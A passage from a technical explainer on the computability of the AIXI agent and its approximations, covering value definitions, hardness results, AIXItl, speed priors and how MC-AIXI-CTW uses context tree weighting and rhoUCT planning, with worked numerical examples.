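($V$ and $W$ follow the journal version; the 2015 paper on AIXI swaps them.) Like the one-line formula for AIXI, $W$ leaves out the rewards from any future that ends before cycle $m$. As $m$ grows, it loses the rewards from every future that ever ends, while $V$ still counts them.

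Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while going right gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative value of going left is zero because the environment ends. An agent that uses $W$ therefore goes right and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had. Hutter's definition naturally extends the search methods used for games like chess, which have no missing probability.

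The iterative value is also harder to compute, because we would have to know which programs keep producing percepts forever. This is a $\Pi_2$ question, since for every $n$ there must be a step by which the program has printed $n$ percepts. Suppose a program of weight 1/8 gives a reward of 1 in the first cycle and stops printing after cycle 100. It contributes 1/8 (times the discount) for every $m$ up to 100, and nothing after that. The total for a given $m$ can therefore be above or below the iterative value, and we cannot tell how many of the programs that contribute to it will stop later.

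If no reward is negative, looking one cycle further ahead never lowers the total in the recursive value. We can therefore approximate the total from below by running more programs for longer while looking further ahead. Dividing the total by the probability of the history gives a limit computable result, as it did for Solomonoff's conditional probabilities.

Leike and Hutter's journal version uses the recursive value except in a section on the iterative value's problems. Wyeth and Hutter later showed that the recursive value also follows from a general method for calculating expectations when the probabilities sum to less than one.

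### A limit-computable agent

Using the recursive value and requiring only epsilon-optimality lowers the agent's level to $\Delta_2$ for any universal machine. The program keeps an estimate of each action's value and improves all the estimates in parallel. It keeps its current choice until another action looks better by more than a small margin. Because the estimates converge, they eventually change too little to cause another switch. The final choice is at most slightly worse than the best action. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a grid, which has the same effect.

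Small losses could add up if the agent accepted one in every cycle. To prevent this, the margin can shrink each cycle, for example by half, so that the losses add up to a fixed amount however long the agent lives. Leike and Hutter also point out that epsilon itself can shrink to zero at any computable rate, so that the policy's value converges to AIXI's. They conclude that settling for epsilon-optimality is not very restrictive, and use the same technique to build a limit-computable agent with a learning guarantee that AIXI lacks.

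### One half, or one if a program halts

Allowing small errors makes ties harmless, but it does not help when a lot of reward depends on whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter show this with an environment $\nu$ that behaves like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ until the agent has observed a run of ones followed by a zero, where the length of the run encodes a program. If the agent then goes left, it gets a reward of 1/2 at every step. If it goes right, it gets a reward of 1 at every step if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends.

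The environment $\nu$ is lower semicomputable, because the probability of the reward for going right can start at zero and rise when the program halts. Leike and Hutter give $\nu$ a large weight in a new universal mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{1}{8}\xi$. Since $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probabilities to all observations before the choice, those observations don't change their relative weights.

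| Contribution to the action's score | Program halts | Program never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Left, from $\nu$ | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Right, from $\nu$ | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 0 |
| Either action, from $\xi$ | between 0 and 1/8 | between 0 and 1/8 |
| Better action | right, by at least 1/8 | left, by at least 1/8 |

The contribution from $\xi$ is too small to change which action is better. An agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best value must go right if the program halts and left if it doesn't, so its policy solves the halting problem. On a universal machine with this mixture, even epsilon-optimal AIXI is uncomputable if epsilon is 1/9 or less.

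The limit-computable agent starts with left as its provisional choice and runs the program in the background. If the program halts, the agent switches to right. The program causes at most one switch, and the agent's final choice is correct.

### Is AIXI "asymptotically computable"?

Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", while Leike and Hutter state in the abstracts of both their papers on AIXI that it is not limit computable. These claims apply to different versions of AIXI, so they do not contradict each other, even though they appear to concern the same property.

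Veness and colleagues are referring to the formula with a finite horizon. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* used the phrase earlier, as a conclusion drawn from the fact that the mixture can be approximated from below. Hutter had also written in his original paper that AIXI's action is "still approximable or computable in the limit".

With a finite horizon, the value of each action is limit computable. If one action is strictly the best, a program that always reports the action with the highest current estimate will eventually settle on it. In an exact tie, the program's answer may keep changing forever. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which approximates optimal agents in the same way, proves that the value of the selected action approaches the optimum even if the selection changes infinitely often. So "asymptotically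 computable" is correct for AIXI's values, and for its actions except in ties.

Leike and Hutter's claim is about exactly optimal behaviour, and their hardness results establish it only for the version of AIXI that uses discounting and the iterative value. For that version, on a suitably chosen universal machine, even an epsilon-optimal policy is $\Pi_2$-hard and therefore not limit computable. For AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with the recursive value, the corresponding result is only $\Sigma_1$-hardness. Limit-computable functions can be $\Sigma_1$-hard, so this leaves open whether the exact version of the agent that Veness and colleagues describe is limit computable. The journal version repeats the general claim in its abstract, although it has adopted the recursive value. Its discussion section is more careful, and claims only to have shown that an epsilon-approximation is limit computable.

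The gap between $\Sigma_1$ and $\Delta_3$ depends on ties between actions. The environment based on whether a program halts on every input proves that detecting exact ties can be $\Pi_2$-hard, but only for an agent that plans in that environment alone. AIXI's mixture includes many other environments, whose contributions could make the two actions' values unequal. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories for some universal machine, a program could store the right choice for each of those histories, and exact AIXI with the recursive value would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter list the frequency of ties as an open question for the iterative version.

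Most of the lower bounds depend on the choice of universal machine. The theorem that no program computes AIXI holds for every universal machine, but Leike and Hutter proved the hardness results for epsilon-optimal AIXI only for machines they built for the purpose. They do not know whether similar results hold for every machine.

The dogmatic prior shows how much this can matter. With the weights used earlier, after any history in which the agent has always gone left, AIXI estimates that the value of "always go left" is at most 1/11 below the best available value. A trivial program that always goes left is therefore nearly optimal by AIXI's standards for as long as it runs. It fails the formal definition of epsilon-optimality only because the definition also covers histories in which the agent has gone right.

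### No signal that the answer is good

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes limit-computable functions from "estimable" ones. A program can approximate an estimable function to any precision we specify in advance, then stop. A limit-computable function can be approximated only to an "arbitrary but unknown precision". Its program is an anytime algorithm, meaning we can interrupt it whenever we like and get an answer, but we can't tell from the output how close that answer is.

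In the halting example, suppose the program in the background has run for a trillion steps without halting. The agent currently chooses to go left, which is right if the program never halts but wrong if it halts at the next step. The agent has no general way to compute how long to wait, because a computable limit on how long halting programs run would solve the halting problem.

The agent also has to act at some point, and it cannot take back an action if the background calculation later corrects its answer. Any computable rule for when to stop calculating makes the agent an ordinary program. On the machine from the halting example, every ordinary program falls at least 1/9 short of the best value after some history.

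## What does a limit on computing time buy?

If we limit the length and running time of every program in AIXI's formula, no program can run forever, and the sum over programs becomes finite. An ordinary computer can then evaluate it, so the agent is computable. This means only that its calculation eventually ends. The calculation may still take longer than the age of the universe, and part of that time has nothing to do with learning.

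### Planning in a known world

Suppose the agent already has a complete and correct model of its environment. If the environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent always sees which state it is in, planning means finding one best action for each combination of state and number of remaining steps. Standard methods do this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model.

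Planning is much harder in a partially observable Markov decision process, where several states can produce the same observation, as when a robot moves through a building with identical corridors. The robot's best action may depend on everything it has seen so far, and with two possible observations at each of fifty steps there are about $10^{15}$ histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observable problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem or proved that none exists.

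Settling for a good policy instead of the best one does not help in the worst case. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy worth any fixed fraction of the best one, even 1%, unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time. Fast algorithms may still do well on many problems, and Lusena and colleagues suggest that experiments may be the most appropriate way to judge them.

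These results apply to finite horizons. With an infinite horizon, some versions of the problem are undecidable, so no algorithm can always tell whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Discounting makes this less serious, because an epsilon-optimal agent can ignore rewards that are far enough in the future.

If the model is a compact description instead of a table of all the states, even a fully observable problem can provably take more than polynomial time to solve. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, which are about as compact as descriptions can be, and Leike and Hutter note that its environments are more general than partially observable Markov decision processes. Learning the right model faster would not reduce any of this difficulty.

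### Limiting the environments

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to replace its universal mixture with a mixture over environments of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. (In this section $t$ counts computing steps, and $k$ numbers the cycles.) Hutter considers this agent first. With $|A|$ possible actions, $|E|$ possible percepts and a horizon of $h$ cycles, choosing one action takes time of the order

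$$(|A|\,|E|)^{h} \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

The first factor is the expectimax tree and the second is the number of programs. In the Pacman game that Veness and colleagues used to test MC-AIXI-CTW, each action and percept together take 26 bits. Looking four cycles ahead gives a tree with $2^{104}$ leaves, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$. At $10^{18}$ leaves a second, a computer would need about 640,000 years to choose one move, even if it knew the rules of the game. (MC-AIXI-CTW samples some of the futures instead of listing them all.)

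Hutter rejects this design as useless in practice because it is superior only to agents that also plan by brute force, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly. This objection would hold even if the factor $2^l$ were harmless. The restriction on environments can also exclude the true one, for example when it involves the chemistry of biomolecules or a strong opponent, both of which are hard to calculate.

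### How AIXItl works

AIXItl, Hutter's preferred design, puts the limits on candidate agents instead of environments. It searches through programs that choose actions, and each program may plan in any way it likes. In every cycle, a candidate program $p$ reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w$, its rating. The rating is supposed to be a lower bound on the future reward that the universal mixture $\xi$ predicts for an agent that goes on following $p$. Hutter calls $p$ a valid approximation if

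$$w_k \le V^{p}_{\xi}(h) \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h$$

so a valid program may underrate itself but never overrate itself. The agent works as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a chosen formal system, that some program is valid. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
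3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history for up to $t$ steps. If a program does not finish in time, set its rating to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Such proofs are possible because Hutter does not divide the value by the probability of the history, which makes the value lower semicomputable as long as rewards are never negative. A candidate can run some environment programs for a while, add up the rewards, and output the total as its rating. Running more environments can only raise the total, so the rating is valid. With enough time, such candidates get arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

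### What the theorem compares

The optimality theorem for AIXItl covers every program $p$ that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a validity proof of at most $l_P$ bits. After every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as $p$'s. This follows immediately, because AIXItl always picks the program with the highest rating from a set that includes $p$. Hutter therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$.

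The theorem therefore compares ratings, which can differ greatly from rewards. Suppose there are three candidates at some point in the agent's life, all within the limits on length and time:

| Program | Value under $\xi$ | Rating | Validity proof within $l_P$ bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | no |

AIXItl follows B, the worst of the three, because A cannot justify a high rating within $t$ steps, even though it chooses good actions, and the proof that C's rating is correct is too long or does not exist. Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs could find good actions without somehow justifying them, but he concedes that the justification might not yield a good estimate of value. The formal system may also be unable to prove that some valid programs are valid. A more powerful system would admit more of them, though a system that proved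 falsehoods could admit programs whose ratings are too high.

AIXItl can change programs in every cycle, which creates another gap. Suppose program A starts a long plan and correctly rates itself 0.9, but rates itself only 0.05 in the next cycle. This is allowed, since a valid rating can be far too low. If program B then rates itself 0.1, AIXItl switches to B and may abandon the plan halfway. The rating of 0.9 was valid for an agent that stuck with A. Because AIXItl can switch, its own expected reward can fall below its rating. Hutter mentions the related problem that a program must be able to continue strategies begun by others. He compares this to taking over someone else's chess game, and expects less trouble where tasks come in separate episodes.

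In his abstract, Hutter describes AIXItl as effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time and length, but he omits the condition about proofs. He also writes that AIXItl is, roughly speaking, a computable solution to AI problems if one exists. The theorem supports this only for a solution whose ratings are high and provably valid, and even then AIXItl might switch away from it.

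The ratings also depend on AIXI's prior, so limiting the computation doesn't fix a bad choice of universal machine. With the dogmatic prior from earlier, going right has a value of at most 0.09, so no valid program that goes right can be rated higher than that. A valid program that always goes left outranks them once its rating reaches 0.1.

### The cost of trying every program

AIXItl's computing time per cycle is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. The horizon does not appear because AIXItl doesn't build an expectimax tree of its own. But even at a length of 100 bits, enough for only about a dozen characters of text, there are $2^{100}$ programs, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Running one step of each would take about 40,000 years at $10^{18}$ steps a second.

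The search for proofs comes before the first cycle and takes time of the order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. It is normally the slower part, because a proof that a program is valid has to contain the program and so is usually much longer than the program itself. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes about $10^{307}$ steps.

Faster computers help very little, since each additional bit of program length doubles the computation per cycle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, AIXItl's maximum program length could grow by two bits a year. Twenty years of growth would reduce the 40,000 years to about a second, but reaching a second with programs of 1,000 bits would take 470 years.

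Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the capability of AI in general will grow in proportion to computation or whether steady gains will require exponentially more of it. AIXItl's computing time grows exponentially with program length by design, and no theorem establishes how much an extra bit of length would improve its behaviour.

### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

AIXItl gives every program the same amount of time. Levin search gives a program of length $\ell(p)$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the total time, so short programs run much faster than long ones. It applies to problems where we can quickly check a proposed answer, such as factoring a large number. The search runs all programs in parallel, checks their outputs, and stops at the first correct answer. If a 20-bit program can find and check the answer in 1,000 steps, Levin search needs at most about a billion steps.

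This method removes the need to choose $l$ and $t$ in advance, and the penalty depends on the length of the program that succeeds rather than the longest one allowed. But it needs a quick way to check a solution, and Hutter notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) that reinforcement learning cannot be put into this form. An agent has no quick test for whether an action was the best one available.

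Hutter's own construction replaces the check with a proof. It starts from a precise specification of a function and does three things in parallel:

- It spends 10% of its time listing proofs that some program $p$ computes the function within a time bound $t_p$.
- It spends another 10% evaluating these time bounds for the input $x$.
- With the remaining 80% it runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, stopping regularly to see whether a better one has turned up.

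For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to evaluate the bound. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$. If there is a provably faster way to multiply matrices that nobody has discovered, this algorithm already runs within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices.

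The exponential factor is now in the constants. Hutter estimates $c_p$ at about $40 \cdot 2^{n+1} \cdot n^2$ for a proof of $n$ bits. For a proof of only 100 bits, this is about $10^{36}$ steps, or about 30 billion years at $10^{18}$ steps a second. We could apply the construction to AIXItl, and if some much faster program provably chose the same actions, the factor $2^l$ would eventually disappear from the computing time per cycle. We could not use the construction to compute AIXI, because the time bound refers to programs that compute the specified function, and no program computes AIXI.

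### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed charging for time in the prior, so that a hypothesis loses weight if its program is slow. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare his prior, $S_{Fast}$, with a variant of their own:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over programs that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print it. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that the exponent is $-2\ell(p)$, so each bit of length counts twice.

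Suppose program A has 10 bits and takes about a million ($2^{20}$) steps to print the data, while program B has 24 bits and takes 32 steps. Solomonoff's prior favours A by 16,384 to 1. Under $S_{Kt}$, A has weight $2^{-30}$ and B has weight $2^{-29}$, so B is favoured by 2 to 1. Schmidhuber's prior still favours A, by about 8,000 to 1, because it penalises B's extra length more heavily than $S_{Kt}$ does.

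Penalizing programs for running time also makes the prior computable. A program loses weight the longer it runs, so we can bound the weight not yet counted, which is impossible with Solomonoff's prior. Schmidhuber's prior comes from an algorithm that runs programs in phases, and after phase $k$ the missing contributions add up to at most $2^{-k}$. We can therefore choose a precision in advance and stop once we reach it.

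The cost in predictive accuracy is small if the data come from a fast source. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps. Solomonoff's total squared error on this sequence is at most 693, however long it gets. With $S_{Kt}$, the program's weight also shrinks by a factor of $n^2$, which adds $2 \ln n$ to the bound, or about 28 after a million symbols. The bound now rises forever, but only logarithmically. Filan and colleagues prove the following results:

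| | $S_{Fast}$ (Schmidhuber) | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | At most logarithmically many errors | At most logarithmically many errors |
| Random sources with probabilities estimable in polynomial time | Open question | Extra loss grows at most like $\sqrt{n \log n}$ |
| Computing time in general | At most exponential, but not polynomial | At most doubly exponential, but not polynomial |
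| Computing time on a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | At most exponential |

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that is accurate enough. As in the earlier proof for Solomonoff's prior, a program could use the approximation to print the less likely symbol at each step. The predictor would then be wrong every time on a sequence where it should make only logarithmically many errors. A predictor that learns every sequence in such a class cannot itself belong to the class. An older method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but only because its user must fix a particular polynomial in advance, and it can fail on sources that need more time than that polynomial allows.

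All of these results are about prediction. An agent with a speed prior still has to plan, and the theorems do not bound the reward it loses by underweighting environments that are slow to compute.

### Languages without infinite loops

Another approach excludes only the programs that never finish. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) replaces Turing machines with a language in which every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus. The resulting agent, UCAI, has no fixed limit on the length or running time of its environment programs. There are still infinitely many of them, but their weights have a finite sum, so the agent can calculate the value of an action to any precision by running enough of them. For example, once the programs left to run have a combined weight of 0.001, they can change an expected reward between 0 and 1 by at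 most 0.001.

Exact ties would still be a problem, but Katayama avoids them by choosing the least significant digits of the prior weights at random. Ties then have probability zero, so the agent can find the best action exactly with probability one.

The title's claim of greater power is about the range of environments. AIXItl limits the length and running time of candidate agents, and their ratings refer to the full universal mixture. Katayama describes it as limiting environment programs instead, which is true of the bounded mixture that Hutter rejected. UCAI has a larger model class than that bounded mixture, but this does not imply that it would collect more reward than AIXItl.

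UCAI's class of environments is still smaller than AIXI's. If we number the programs in the terminating language, we can define an environment whose percept in cycle $n$ always differs from the one program $n$ would give. An ordinary program can compute this environment, because every program it runs will finish. No program in the language can, because its percept would have to differ from itself in the cycle matching its own number. So a language that guarantees termination always leaves out some computable environments. The guarantee also doesn't make the agent fast, because UCAI still has to search the expectimax tree, and a program that is certain to finish can take any finite amount of time.

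## How does MC-AIXI-CTW replace the parts that cannot be computed?

To run on an ordinary computer, an agent needs a mixture of models that it can average quickly and a planner that doesn't examine every possible future. Veness and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm for each. They used context tree weighting (CTW) for learning, a data compression method that quickly computes an exact average over an enormous number of simple models. They used UCT for planning, a search method whose rule for choosing moves had worked well in programs for the board game Go. They called their versions FAC-CTW and rhoUCT, and the agent that combines them MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW).

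### Prediction suffix trees

CTW predicts bits, so the agent stores its history as a string of zeros and ones. The models in its mixture are prediction suffix trees. To make a prediction with such a tree, start from the most recent bit and go back one bit at a time until you reach a leaf. The leaf holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Veness and colleagues give this example:

| History ends in | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
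|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 00 | 0.5 |

After 1110, the last bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, so the probability is 0.3. The first two bits make no difference.

The agent knows neither the right tree nor the right probabilities. It estimates the probability at each leaf from the bits that have followed that context so far, using a formula called the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability of another 1 is

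$$\frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

With no data, this probability is 1/2. After a single zero it is 1/4, and after ten zeros it is 1/22. Bayes' rule gives the same formula for a coin of unknown bias $\theta$ if the prior density is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, a prior that favours strongly biased coins.

Multiplying the successive estimates gives the probability of the whole sequence. This probability depends only on how many 0s and 1s the sequence contains, so a sequence of one 0 and one 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in either order.

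The halves in the formula matter when a context always leads to the same bit. For 1,000 zeros in a row, the KT estimator gives a probability of about 1/56, while the older Laplace estimator, $(b+1)/(a+b+2)$, gives 1/1001. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) proves that for $n$ bits the KT estimator needs at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n + 1$ more bits of code than the best fixed probability. No such bound holds for the Laplace estimator. For the 1,000 zeros, the KT estimator needs about 5.8 extra bits, just under the limit of about 6.

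### A prior over trees

The prior probability of a tree $S$ is $2^{-\Gamma(S)}$, where $\Gamma(S)$ is the length of a code that describes its shape. The code lists the tree's nodes starting from the root, with a 1 for each node that splits and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth $D$ need no symbol because they cannot split. The tree in the example has the code 10100 if $D$ is 3, so its prior is 1/32. If $D$ is 2, the code is 101 and the prior is 1/8.

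A tree's prior is the probability of generating it by tossing a fair coin at every node above the maximum depth to decide whether the node splits, so the priors of all the trees add up to one.

In principle, the agent could now compute the probability of its history under every tree, multiply each by the tree's prior, and add up the results, but there are too many trees to do this in practice. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 5 of depth at most 2, and 26, 677 and 458,330 for maximum depths of 3, 4 and 5. Each number is one more than the square of the previous one, so there are about $10^{181}$ trees of depth at most 10.

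Earlier compression methods avoided this sum by estimating which tree was right. Willems and colleagues objected that such methods need settings that make no difference in the long run but can matter a great deal for sequences of realistic length. They kept the full average over trees and found a fast way to compute it.

### The recursion

CTW uses one complete binary tree of depth $D$, called the context tree, and keeps counts of zeros and ones at every node. A node's label is its context with the most recent bit first, so node 01 records the bits that came after a 1 followed by a 0. Cutting branches off the context tree can produce any smaller tree, whose leaves already hold the counts it needs.

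Write $P_{kt}(n)$ for the KT probability of all the bits recorded at node $n$. The weighted probability of a node at the maximum depth is just $P_{kt}(n)$. For every other node it is

$$P_w(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt}(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w(n0)\,P_w(n1)$$

The two terms correspond to the two results of the coin toss. If the node does not split, a single KT estimate covers all its bits. If it splits, each bit belongs to one of the two children, so the children's probabilities multiply. Each child's value is already an average over every possible subtree below it, and multiplying the two averages gives the average over all pairs of subtrees. Repeating this calculation from the bottom of the tree up therefore makes the value at the root exactly the sum over all the trees.

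### A worked example

Veness and colleagues illustrate the context tree with an example that has a maximum depth of two and the history 1001. The first two bits serve only as context, so the tree predicts the third bit, 0, and the fourth bit, 1.

The third bit follows 10. Its context is node 01, so we record a 0 at that leaf, at node 0 above it, and at the root. The fourth bit follows 00, so we record a 1 at node 00, at node 0 and at the root. The recursion then gives the following values:

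| Node | Bits recorded | $P_{kt}$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16 |
| 1, and both nodes below it | none | 1 | 1 |
| Root | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (3/16 × 1) = 5/32 |

The probability of the two bits together is 5/32, and the root's value after the third bit alone is 1/2. The predicted probability that the fourth bit is 1 is therefore (5/32) / (1/2) = 5/16.

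With only five trees, we can check the result by adding them up directly:

| Contexts used by the tree | Code | Prior | Probability of the two bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/64 |
| The last bit | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| The last bit, and the one before it after a 0 | 101 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| The last bit, and the one before it after a 1 | 110 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
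| The last two bits | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/64 |
| Total | | 1 | | 10/64 = 5/32 |

Two of the trees, 101 and 111, have separate leaves for the contexts 10 and 00. In these trees, the zero after 10 did not raise the probability of a zero after 00, so they gave the fourth bit a probability of 1/2, while the other three gave it 1/4. This raises the combined share of 101 and 111 in the mixture from 1/4 to 2/5. CTW never calculates these shares tree by tree, but its next prediction reflects them.

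### The cost of one prediction

A new bit changes the counts only at the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so only those nodes need new values. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several tasks, the path has 97 nodes, while the number of trees in the mixture has more than $10^{28}$ digits. For depth $D$, each bit takes time of order $D$, whereas adding up the trees one by one would take time of order $2^{2^D}$.

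To find the probability that the next bit is 1, a program can add a 1 provisionally, divide the new root value by the old one, and then take the 1 out again. It can also work up the path and blend the KT estimates it finds there. At each node, the weight of that node's own estimate is

$$\beta = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}P_{kt}}{P_w}$$

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which uses CTW to evaluate machine-written text, calls this the stopping weight. It is the probability, given the data, that the true tree, if it reaches this node, stops there. The remaining weight goes to the blended prediction from the child on the path.

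In the example, just before the fourth bit, the leaf 00 has no data and predicts 1/2. Node 0 has seen one zero, so its own estimate is 1/4. Its stopping weight is 1/2, so blending its estimate with the leaf's prediction gives 3/8. The root also has an estimate of 1/4 and a stopping weight of 1/2, so the final prediction is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/8 = 5/16, as before.

The root value shrinks with almost every bit, so the program should store logarithms to keep the value from rounding to zero. The program need not create a node until the history first reaches it, which keeps the tree far smaller than a complete one. Programmers can check their results against the R package *bacontrees* (2026), which can reproduce the original CTW probabilities exactly.

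### Conditioning on actions

CTW was designed to predict sequences that the predictor doesn't influence, but an environment's percepts also depend on the agent's actions. Veness and colleagues solve this by adding the bits of each action to the history without updating any counts. The action bits then serve as context for later percept bits, but the model never assigns them a probability. The root value is therefore the probability of the percepts given the actions, which is what the planner needs.

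Suppose each action is encoded as one bit, and a reward of 1 always follows action 1. A tree that splits on the action bit can learn this pattern from a few examples. The model does not have to learn how often the agent chooses action 1, which depends on the planner.

The first version of the agent, described in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), used one tree for all percept bits. This design is weak because a context contains only recent bits, with no record of what they stand for. If the last few bits are all zero, the context may not show whether the next bit belongs to an observation or a reward, and the tree then counts both kinds together.

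One remedy would be to treat each percept as a single symbol, since the recursion also works for larger alphabets. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) gives a form in which a node has one child for each symbol and the values of all the children are multiplied together. But a percept in the Pacman task has 24 bits, so there would be nearly 17 million symbols, and nothing learned about one percept would apply to another that differed from it by a single bit.

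FAC-CTW, short for factored action-conditional CTW, uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept. In Pacman, 16 trees predict the observation and 8 predict the reward. Each tree also uses the earlier bits of the same percept as context, so the reward can depend on the observation that comes with it. The first tree has depth $D$, the second $D+1$, and so on, so that every tree covers the same stretch of the past.

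The probability of a percept is the product of the trees' predictions for its bits. This product is also an exact mixture, over every way of choosing one prediction suffix tree for each bit. Each combination has prior 2^(−L), where L is the sum of its trees' code lengths.

### Planning by sampling

The expectimax tree is just as large with a fast model, and Pacman's tree is too large to search even four cycles deep. RhoUCT avoids listing every branch by simulating a few hundred possible futures, with more simulations for actions that have done well so far.

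It builds a search tree with two kinds of node, which correspond to the maxima and sums in the expectimax formula. At a decision node the agent has to choose an action. At a chance node it has acted and the model supplies the percept. Each node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and their average reward from that point to the horizon. A simulation has four phases:

1. Selection: start from the present history and move down the tree. At a decision node, choose an action by the rule below. At a chance node, draw a percept from FAC-CTW, one bit at a time.
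2. Expansion: on reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
3. Rollout: from there to the horizon, choose actions uniformly at random and keep drawing percepts from the model.
4. Backpropagation: return along the path to the root, add one to each node's visit count, and update its average with the reward collected from that node onwards.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root of the search tree. It can stop after any number of simulations and still choose an action.

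UCT does the same with the states of a Markov decision process. Veness and colleagues replaced the state with the agent's whole history, so rhoUCT also works when the agent cannot see its environment's state.

The rule for choosing actions comes from research on bandit problems. At a decision node with history $h$, rhoUCT first tries every action once. After that, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

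$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{H(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after taking $a$, $H$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards in a cycle. $T(h)$ and $T(ha)$ are the visit counts of the node and the action. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried.

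Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and four cycles remain. After 20 visits, the search has tried left 16 times with an average total reward of 2.0, and right 4 times with an average of 1.6. With $C = 1$, left scores 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 and right scores 0.40 + 0.87 = 1.27, so the next simulation goes right. With $C = 0.1$, left scores 0.54 and right 0.49, so it goes left. Increasing $C$ makes the search tree shallower, with more branches.

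At this decision node, the stored average is (16 × 2.0 + 4 × 1.6) / 20 = 1.92, while expectimax would use the better action's value, 2.0. RhoUCT never takes a maximum when it updates the tree, but as the rule sends a growing share of simulations to the better action, the average moves towards that action's value.

The rollouts cause a different error because they estimate the value of a new action from random play, which undervalues actions that lead to high reward only with careful follow-up. The estimate improves as the tree grows beyond that action and the search chooses later actions instead of picking them at random. But each simulation adds at most one decision node, so 500 simulations cover at most 500 possible histories.

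### Learning during a simulation

With five steps left, the toy agent that chose between left and right explored because it could use what it learned from the first reward. A planner can find a plan that explores for this reason only if its model learns from simulated percepts.

FAC-CTW therefore treats each simulated percept as if it were real. It adds the bits to its counts, recalculates the values along the paths, and uses the changed model to draw the next percept. At the end of the simulation, the trees describe a history that never happened, so the agent has to restore them before the next one starts. Copying all the trees each time would be slow. Instead, the program goes back through the simulated bits in reverse order and subtracts each one from the counts it changed. (It can also make temporary copies of the affected nodes and discard them afterwards.)

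In Pacman, a single percept changes about 2,600 nodes in the 24 trees. A decision with 500 simulations of four cycles each therefore takes about five million node updates and as many reversals. This number stays the same however long the agent has run, though the trees can keep using more memory.

The complete agent repeats five steps:

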